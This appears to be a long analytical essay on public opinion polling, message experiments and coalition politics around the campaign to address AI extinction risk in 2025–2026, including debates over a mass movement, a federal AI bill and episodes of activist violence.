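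Britain's unions have mostly focused on how AI affects work. In 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the main union federation, published a draft law to protect people when employers use AI to hire, manage or dismiss them. Concern about extinction has gained more ground in Parliament. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a campaign by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI. ControlAI reached them mostly through meetings, without a large popular movement behind it. This is closer to how asteroid researchers persuaded Congress than to how the nuclear freeze movement did.

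### Who started the new organisations?

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, is the most direct attempt to build a popular movement around the risk of extinction from AI. Its *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argues that organised supporters change what politicians can risk doing, even when they already agree. But PauseAI is not a broad movement as defined here, however large it grows, because people like Rehman join it because they are worried about extinction.

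Humans in Control tries to reach everyone else. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, after interviewing AI researchers about these risks and working to recruit people to AI safety. Jon Warnow, another co-founder of 350.org, took over as director in August after becoming worried about advanced AI. The group's volunteers talk about jobs, data centres, scams and child safety as well as catastrophic risk, but its ultimate aim is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. The group announced this on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it asked for volunteers, donations and introductions.

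People from the older AI safety groups have started other alliances. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, founded Evitable, one of Irreplaceable's partners. These connections may be the wide bridges that Centola and Macy thought a demanding idea needs to spread. A climate activist in 2026 could hear the extinction argument from Aroneanu, Warnow and McKibben, who all helped found 350.org, instead of from a stranger on an internet forum.

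Irreplaceable had founders from outside the AI safety community, which makes it the best candidate for a broad movement that chose to take up the concern on its own. Its recruitment page names superintelligence as something it exists to prevent, so the concern was more than a slogan for one protest. But if most of its money came from donors who already feared extinction, Irreplaceable would be weaker evidence that the left had taken up the cause without help. A growing number of small donations from union members and students would be much stronger evidence.

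## What do surveys and experiments show about public concern?

Polls measure union members' concern directly, whereas a union leader can endorse a warning about AI that few members ever think about. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are worried that AI could threaten humanity, but far fewer choose AI when asked which issues matter most to them.

### From a quarter to three quarters

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, and 63 percent said the same about AI becoming so advanced that humans could no longer control it. In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, since one person giving up a chatbot would do almost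 nothing to make humanity safer.

Other pollsters have reported very different figures. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey, and YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in March 2026. The Argument, an American magazine, polled registered voters a few months before Jacob Coxon's resignation. Two polls came out soon after the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one, which Public First conducted for Politico, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other.

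| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | Whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years" | 25% yes |
| YouGov, March 2026 | US adults | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
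| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | US adults, online | How large the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

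Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could truthfully say they are somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would not call extinction likely. Answers also depend on the conditions stated in the question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that about half thought significant harm to humanity very likely without safeguards. We can't infer from this how many expect such harm with the safeguards they think governments will adopt.

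These polls can't show whether concern rose after Coxon's post, because no two of them asked the same question. Pollsters who repeated a question mostly found smaller changes. The Australian figure had been 20 percent in 2023. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The largest change was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

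Americans' views of global warming divided in a similar way after the late 1990s. But the division over AI may be recent. In October 2025, Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* measured how much 16 possible problems with AI worried Americans. Clearer Thinking, the website that published the study, reports that political alignment had no significant effect.

American opinion is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. According to GovAI's review of survey research, *What does the public think about AI?*, people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Britain and the United States. Optimism about AI doesn't necessarily mean optimism about survival, since Chinese respondents in Coleman and colleagues' study thought extinction from any cause was more likely than American respondents did.

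### What are people afraid of, and what do they want done?

Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two percent said humans, and 33 percent said AI agents. Some of the people who think AI could destroy humanity may therefore be imagining a government or terrorist group with a new weapon, which is a different danger from the one Coxon described. They might want stricter controls on who can use AI, which would do little to stop an AI that its own makers could not control.

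Support for a pause also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed with pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31 percent wanted to continue, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Later that month, Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which 47 percent chose, while 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when the only alternative is to continue would probably accept a slowdown instead.

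### Two voters in a hundred

The Argument's poll is especially useful because it asked the same voters about likelihood and priority. While 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause extinction, only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. 25 percent thought extinction likely without giving AI that priority, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. In 1959, by contrast, most Americans put war first.

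Those two voters were about a third of the six who gave AI priority. Voters as a whole were nearly as likely to expect extinction, so most of those who prioritized AI probably had other reasons, such as jobs. Because the numbers are small and rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half.

Older surveys seem to show the same gap but are harder to interpret. Wilson, arguing for more public outreach, cites one in which 22 percent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all. The other 28 percent worried more, and they could include everyone in the 22 percent. The Argument's figures are better evidence because they measure the overlap.

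AI also gets low numbers on open questions, which give people no list to choose from. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. People named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics more often. A direct question about AI and extinction may therefore suggest the idea to people who would not have thought of it themselves.

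AI's salience has probably risen since then. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take responsible AI more seriously, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, a Public First poll in at least 15 countries placed AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media (2026). The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differed, but polling by Blue Rose Research also suggested a sharp rise in the United States that September. The Argument's figure of 6 percent dates from early summer and is probably too low now.

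Even voters who give AI a high priority may not know how to vote on it if they trust neither party to handle it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, but few had much confidence in either party to manage it.

### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

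Some AI safety advocates argue that warnings about extinction have been backfiring. They cite a figure they credit to Seismic, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. If that were true, concern would have fallen by nearly half during the most prominent campaign so far to raise it.

The figure for a two-year fall is doubtful because Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a single round of interviews in five countries, which can't show a change without an earlier survey for comparison. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent, citing Seismic's report and a British government survey from 2023. Trippenbach and Scala both work for Seismic.

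Answers to the same question cannot both hold steady at 60 percent and fall to 36 percent. The simplest explanation is that the 67 and 36 percent figures come from differently worded questions or from different countries. For example, more people will say they are concerned about a danger than will pick it from a list of their main worries. The Yahoo poll, four months after Seismic's interviews, also found that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to escape human control. Without two surveys that asked comparable people the same question, the supposed halving is not good evidence that concern fell.

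### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues think that warning of extinction is a bad way to mobilise the public, and give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason comes from terror management theory, but when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments with more than 2,000 people, they found no clear sign of the effect.

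The paper's own experiment is more informative. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

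Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last among the themes in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking doesn't measure how much the messages differ in practice. Suppose 12 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 11 percent after reading about extinction. The message about jobs could rank higher every time while recruiting only one more person in every hundred. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One strange message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental-health theme, and a weak message could have done the same for existential risk.

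Participants were also judging which messages appealed to them, which may not match what they would do. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility.

Google searches give some evidence about behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement that many famous scientists signed in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager.

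The paper also suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. But AI's salience appears to have jumped in September 2026 after Coxon's post about extinction, which counts against this. Six weeks later, probably only a few thousand people joined the national walkout whose organizers quoted him. Warnings of extinction could still be much better at attracting attention than at getting people to act.

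### What happens when there is a petition to sign?

A trial in Britain came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

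The petition shows that brief exposure to the subject can lead to a small action, but the figure covers the whole study, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign. Because the top harm scored exactly 100, the index was probably relative, and a score of 14 need not mean that people were only a seventh as willing to act.

Even so, two groups using different methods in different countries both found that extinction came last, which makes each result more believable. Their results differed more on jobs, which did best in America but came well behind environmental harm in Britain. The news may also affect such results. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in participants' comments during a week when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was in the news for producing fake nude images.

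Turnout in early 2026 fitted the same pattern. PauseAI's largest protest up to then brought about 300 people to London in February. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, but PauseAI also had far more people to recruit from in London than the campaign had in one small town.

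### An evening at Harvard

A one-sentence message may be a poor test of an argument that takes an hour to explain. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them.

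Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which the paper reports as a change from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

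People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to draw conclusions about experts, but it makes sense that an argument would have the most effect on people hearing it for the first time.

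The audience was unusually concerned about AI even before Soares began. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent probability in answer to a similar question, though one that didn't assume unimpeded companies. At Harvard, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Presumably, people who dismissed the idea were also less likely to attend.

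Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and say that people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. There was no comparison group that heard something else, and the second survey came straight after the event, so we don't know whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

The share who strongly agreed that AI extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. That is a large change for one evening, but it may not mean that people would rank AI higher against other issues. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, a lesson changed people's estimates but not their priorities. A talk like this one could be a good way to find new volunteers for a small community, but the result is weaker evidence that the same talk would change how a union branch or a church congregation ranked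 AI against wages or housing.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think it would be harmful if campaigners persuaded millions of people that AI might kill everyone. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that prioritizing hypothetical harms diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones. Someone who loses a job because of a biased hiring program needs help now, whether or not a superintelligence later causes harm.

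Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, extend this criticism to the protests of 2026. They note that "AI" can mean a chatbot, a surveillance camera, a data centre or a superintelligence that does not exist. At the same protest, one person may carry a picture of a killer robot and another a sign about the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix think treating all this as one powerful thing makes the technology seem like an independent agent and hides the companies and people responsible for it.

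They call the result a moral panic, a sociologists' term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm done by its target. In the classic cases, newspapers and politicians turn on a marginal group. They argue that much of the alarm about AI instead comes from the heads of AI companies and serves as marketing, as Maréchal had also suggested. If so, protesters who repeat the warning are helping the companies they oppose.

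Their point about vague language is good, and it also applies to the polls, since people who fear "AI" may have quite different dangers in mind. But calling the fear a moral panic assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute, so the label can't be evidence for it.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so if the alarm about existential risk is marketing, it has not won over the public. Some in the industry have themselves argued that the alarm distracts from present problems. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

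Researchers can separately test whether concern about extinction distracts people from present harms. The "finite pool of worry" that Rendall describes would suggest that it does. But fear of one danger from AI could make people more alert to others, or displace worry about something unrelated.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in 2025 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

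This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that a person who starts to worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms. It can't show what happens in institutions, because survey participants who read a few headlines don't have to choose which stories go on a front page or which bills get a hearing.

Funding is a better test of that, and groups working on AI's present harms continued to receive money after attention to extinction surged in spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

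Google search data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after spring 2023. In a statistical model that accounted for general interest in AI, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

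Governments' agendas were more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI safety summit the next month, three of the four sessions on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to harms such as bias, but a critic could reasonably say that existential risk crowded out those harms at the summit.

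None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had made all AI issues more prominent, and groups that work on present harms might have grown even faster if extinction had stayed out of the news. The 2023 evidence also comes from a year when far fewer people were paying attention to extinction than in September 2026. But American voters approved nearly all the measures against data centres two months after Coxon's post, so fear of extinction evidently did not stop them from acting on more immediate harms.

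## Does existential risk stay central when a broad coalition adopts it?

Fear of extinction did not stop Americans from voting against data centres. But some people in AI safety worry that a coalition able to win fights over data centres, jobs and chatbots will eventually stop asking for anything that would prevent extinction. This would be capture, in which the aims of the people who join a movement replace its original aim. It happened to SANE, the American disarmament group, when the Vietnam War pushed disarmament down to ninth on its agenda.

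### The case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted capture in September 2025, when PauseAI was growing and Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish their book. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people who want AI regulation are not thinking about losing control of AI, so a mass movement would have to recruit them through worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies.
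2. Members of a movement commit themselves to specific demands, and many feel betrayed when leaders change them.
3. The policies that would make AI safer keep changing, because the technology does.
4. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders have no agreed measure to justify a new demand.
5. The neighbouring causes are easier to explain and more attractive to politicians.
6. The movement will therefore probably cling to an outdated demand or drift towards a neighbouring cause.

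One of his examples for the third premise is a legal limit on AI models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies later found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which the limit does not restrict. Campaigners who had spent two years teaching people to demand the limit would have had to tell them it was no longer enough. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths.

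Some apparent victories could make things worse. If protesters persuaded companies not to release their most powerful models, the companies might still use them privately, and outsiders would learn less about them.

Leicht also thought a failed movement would do damage. In 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a ban on state AI laws, he believes because the public opposition looked genuine. If donors had organised it, the industry could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as spontaneous public feeling. A senator has little interest in the votes of 5,000 protesters but may treat them as evidence of what millions of others think. They are much weaker evidence if someone recruited them. A failed movement would also hurt experts, because the public would come to know AI safety through its angriest marchers.

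Leicht's premise about changing demands has held up worst. The call for a ban on superintelligence, published a month after his essay, has stayed much the same for over a year. The nuclear freeze campaigners also repeated one simple demand and left the details to specialists. Leicht points to Brexit, where one policy united people with very different motives who then did not put the same energy into other causes. But Nigel Farage later rallied many of the same voters behind Reform UK, which campaigned mainly on immigration. People will apparently follow a leader from one demand to another, so changing demands are less of an obstacle, but there is more danger of the movement being captured.

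The fifth premise has better support, since extinction came last in both of the message experiments described earlier.

### Small groups with narrow demands

Leicht instead proposes separate organisations that each speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth group that made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. A union could do the same on work, and an artists' group on copyright. Such groups would be harder for other causes to capture because they promise so little, and if one of them embarrassed itself, safety researchers would not share the blame.

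The weakness is that a copyright law does nothing to prevent extinction. Leicht expects these groups to provide political influence and cover when a safety bill comes up, but an artists' group that has won its copyright law may have no reason to stay in the coalition.

California offers some support for his approach. In 2025 Encode sponsored a state law, SB 53, together with an economic-justice group and an AI safety organisation. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. It also set up planning for a public computing cluster, which appealed to people who want AI's benefits shared more widely. Both provisions stayed in the final law, though lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits. Three small groups got a law addressing loss of control without needing a mass movement,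 but it mostly requires disclosure.

### Side roads to the same place

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, makes the opposing case. "Normies" are ordinary people outside the AI world. The article describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men.

Alex McCoy, who organised the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argued that persuasion alone would never match the industry's money and influence. He expected Congress to pass some AI legislation whatever the safety community did, and the constituencies that turned up to shape it. He called job losses, surveillance and harm to children symptoms of one disease, a few billionaires with no limits on their power. He argued that people who marched against those harms would be fighting the same companies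 as people who feared extinction.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, said that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wanted advocates to approach parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for video makers, thought the danger was easy to explain to anyone's parents and blamed specialists who treat explaining it as an inconvenience.

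Leicht told Transformer there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it. McCoy considered this attitude typical of a community that avoids politics.

A reader who replied to Transformer found a gap in McCoy's argument. An AI that escapes control acts against its overseers, and this could happen whoever they are. Suppose Congress broke up the AI companies and a public laboratory built superintelligence instead. Someone who had joined the movement because of the billionaires might be satisfied and leave, though the AI could be just as dangerous. McCoy's argument depends on people who join over other issues coming to worry about extinction, and nobody has yet measured how many do. A useful test would be to ask people who joined Irreplaceable over jobs or electricity what they think about extinction a year after joining.

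McCoy was too pessimistic about money. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, had claimed in the spring to have raised $140 million. Six months later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while rival funds that favour safety had become a major source of campaign money. (PACs, or political action committees, raise money for election campaigns.)

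But McCoy was right that money is a poor substitute for voters. Alex Bores, a safety advocate, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June despite some $19 million in support. Leicht used that figure in *The Flood* to argue that spending more on the same candidates would achieve little.

### An astronomer with opinions on zoning

Some advocates want AI safety to stay out of every other argument. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute to deflect it, and keeps posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will wonder whether the asteroid is a real threat if she still has time for zoning. They may also start to see her warning as part of a political package.

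The essay distinguishes the politics AI safety needs, such as treaties and limits on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes that organisations take no position on unrelated issues, that people with public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

Readers raised several objections. One thought avoiding the left had already hurt safety advocates badly, because many of them joined AI companies that a left-wing movement would have taught them to distrust. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, so it would be an odd ally for people who fear AI will become too capable. That reply has been weaker since the autumn of 2026, when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence.

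Another reader suggested that Greta Thunberg had let other causes crowd out the climate. The same reader never doubted that Richard Stallman, a free software campaigner, took climate change seriously, even though he posts about almost everything. Two examples can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a second cause does more harm when it replaces the original one than when it is added to it.

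The essay leaves open whether an extinction treaty could pass without the people who care about jobs and child safety. If it could, those issues would count as hobby politics, and if not, they would be essential. McCoy thinks the treaty would need those people's support. An organisation can partly avoid having to decide by following the example of the nuclear freeze campaign, which kept one demand and asked churches and unions to endorse it without taking up their positions on abortion or wages.

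### A deal on the table

The best test so far came in June 2026, when two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him.

The draft bill would require the largest developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits, with penalties for noncompliance. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes these requirements as national versions of the leading state rules. In return, the industry would get something it had wanted for years, because the bill would override many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes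 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains.

Several safety groups opposed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that the campaign ignored the bill's safety merits and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

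He traces this to the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban on state laws. Its child-safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on the most advanced AI, so AI safety groups could not accept that trade without losing them as allies. He warns that champions of AI safety might end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

If that is right, a movement can be captured while everyone in it still believes in the original aim. The safety groups still wanted to prevent extinction, but their alliances limited the bargains they could make to do so.

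They also had their own reasons to refuse. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think it went far enough to justify overriding the states. Suppose the draft was worth 10 points of safety, the existing state laws were worth 4, and a better federal law in a few years would be worth 30. If the better law has a 30 percent chance of passing, rejecting the draft is worth 11.8 points on average. If the chance is 15 percent, rejecting it is worth only 7.9. Two people who cared only about preventing extinction could therefore disagree about the bill because they estimated that chance differently.

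Leicht is not a neutral judge either. He admits that he liked the draft, and he had been calling for a similar bargain since the previous autumn. In *The Devil You Know*, he urged safety advocates to make a deal with the pro-technology wing of the Republican Party, accepting federal override of state laws in exchange for rules on frontier AI. He also concedes that the 2026 bill would probably have failed anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry as well as labour and civil society.

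A joint letter to congressional leaders, published by Check My Ads, is better evidence about the wider coalition. It acknowledged that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" and listed technical standards, workforce training and transparency, but not catastrophic risk.

Other campaigns treated the extinction demand better.

| Bill or campaign | Part that addressed extinction | What happened to that part |
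|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published plans for catastrophic risk | Became law, without independent audits |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Stayed in, with union and church signatures |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Plans, audits and incident reports | Safety groups opposed the bill over state laws |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Formed the core of the bill |
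| Irreplaceable's walkout, October 2026 | Freeze on advanced AI | Moved to the front of the group's message |

Coalition partners did not remove a provision about extinction in any of these cases. But the declaration is weak evidence, because it required no sacrifice from the signatories and its organisers had prepared carefully. About 90 political and community leaders met in New Orleans in January with a secret guest list, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's chair told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceWar, that he had helped coordinate the project.

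Bargains are better evidence because they force people to show which items they would give up first. The Great American AI Act is the only bargain on the list that clearly divided safety groups' interests from their allies'. These coalitions are also very young, and SANE took almost a decade to move from nuclear weapons to Vietnam.

### One word for several policies

Coalition partners may also agree on a word, such as "stop," but mean different things by it. Leicht raised this problem before the midterms in the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He expected that if unemployment reached 10 percent, people would demand a stop to the use of AI at work. Companies could comply and still build better models for their own use. The table compares how some popular demands would serve different supporters.

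| Demand | People worried about jobs | Neighbours of data centres | People worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop employers replacing staff with AI | Helps a great deal | No effect | Little effect, since training continues |
| Keep the newest models off the market | Helps for a while | Little effect | Could make things worse, if companies use them in private |
| Stop building data centres nationwide | Helps somewhat | Helps a great deal | Helps somewhat, unless building moves abroad |
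| Stop training more powerful models | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps a great deal, if other countries join |

The last two demands offer something to everyone, so a broad coalition for slowing AI is not inherently confused. But companies or politicians can satisfy some members with small concessions. *You've Won Second Prize in a Beauty Contest* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that OpenAI promised, two days after the midterms, to pay the full cost of powering the data centres it owns and to consult local people about them. A neighbour who came to a protest about electricity bills might reasonably stop protesting after that promise, even though it does nothing about superintelligence.

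Leicht thinks an indefinite pause is politically impossible because no government would risk crashing the stock market. But he thinks a modest, coordinated slowdown might work.

### Guilt by association

Leicht's prediction about astroturf came true. In October 2026, the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published *INVESTIGATION*, in which Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI through a network of political funds, charities and advocacy groups. A few weeks later, Williams (2026) made almost the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement was too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead.

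Neither accusation is good evidence that movement-building caused the damage. Leicht himself wrote in 2025 that senior officials were already watching who funded AI safety and dismissing advice they could trace to its main donors. Opponents would probably have made the same charge against a purely expert campaign. The charge also did not stop voters from approving nearly every data-centre restriction the following week, though many of them had probably never heard of effective altruism.

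The worry about extremists became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's chat forum. PauseAI and many of Altman's harshest critics in AI safety condemned the attack, but many people on Instagram cheered it.

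Each side saw the attack as support for its existing view. Leicht's side thought it showed how easily one person could taint a whole cause. Transformer argued that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had brought little violence against oil executives. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, made a related point in an interview with Qureshi. She said that unions could bargain over the terms when factories automated in the twentieth century, but that most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them.

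People can commit violence over AI without believing that it threatens human extinction. *AI populism's warning shots*, from jasmi.news, reports that a few days before the attack on Altman's home, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre found 13 bullet holes at his door and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

A movement's radicals can help or harm its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate climate or animal rights group more after reading about a radical one. The effect came from the radical group's tactics, not its goals. Social Change Lab surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway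 in 2022. People who became more aware of the blockade also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation.

However, when Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 mostly peaceful campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, they found that armed groups fighting at the same time did not help. These groups were associated with lower public participation, which reduced the chance of success.

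Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate, but doubts that AI safety can achieve this, because the same donors fund both. The Center for AI Safety did try to separate them in 2025, when it parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would want the laboratories shut down.

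The attack on Altman's home does not seem to have discredited the extinction warning for long. Five months later, Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, and conservative senators were willing to agree with it.

### Is AI risk becoming a party issue?

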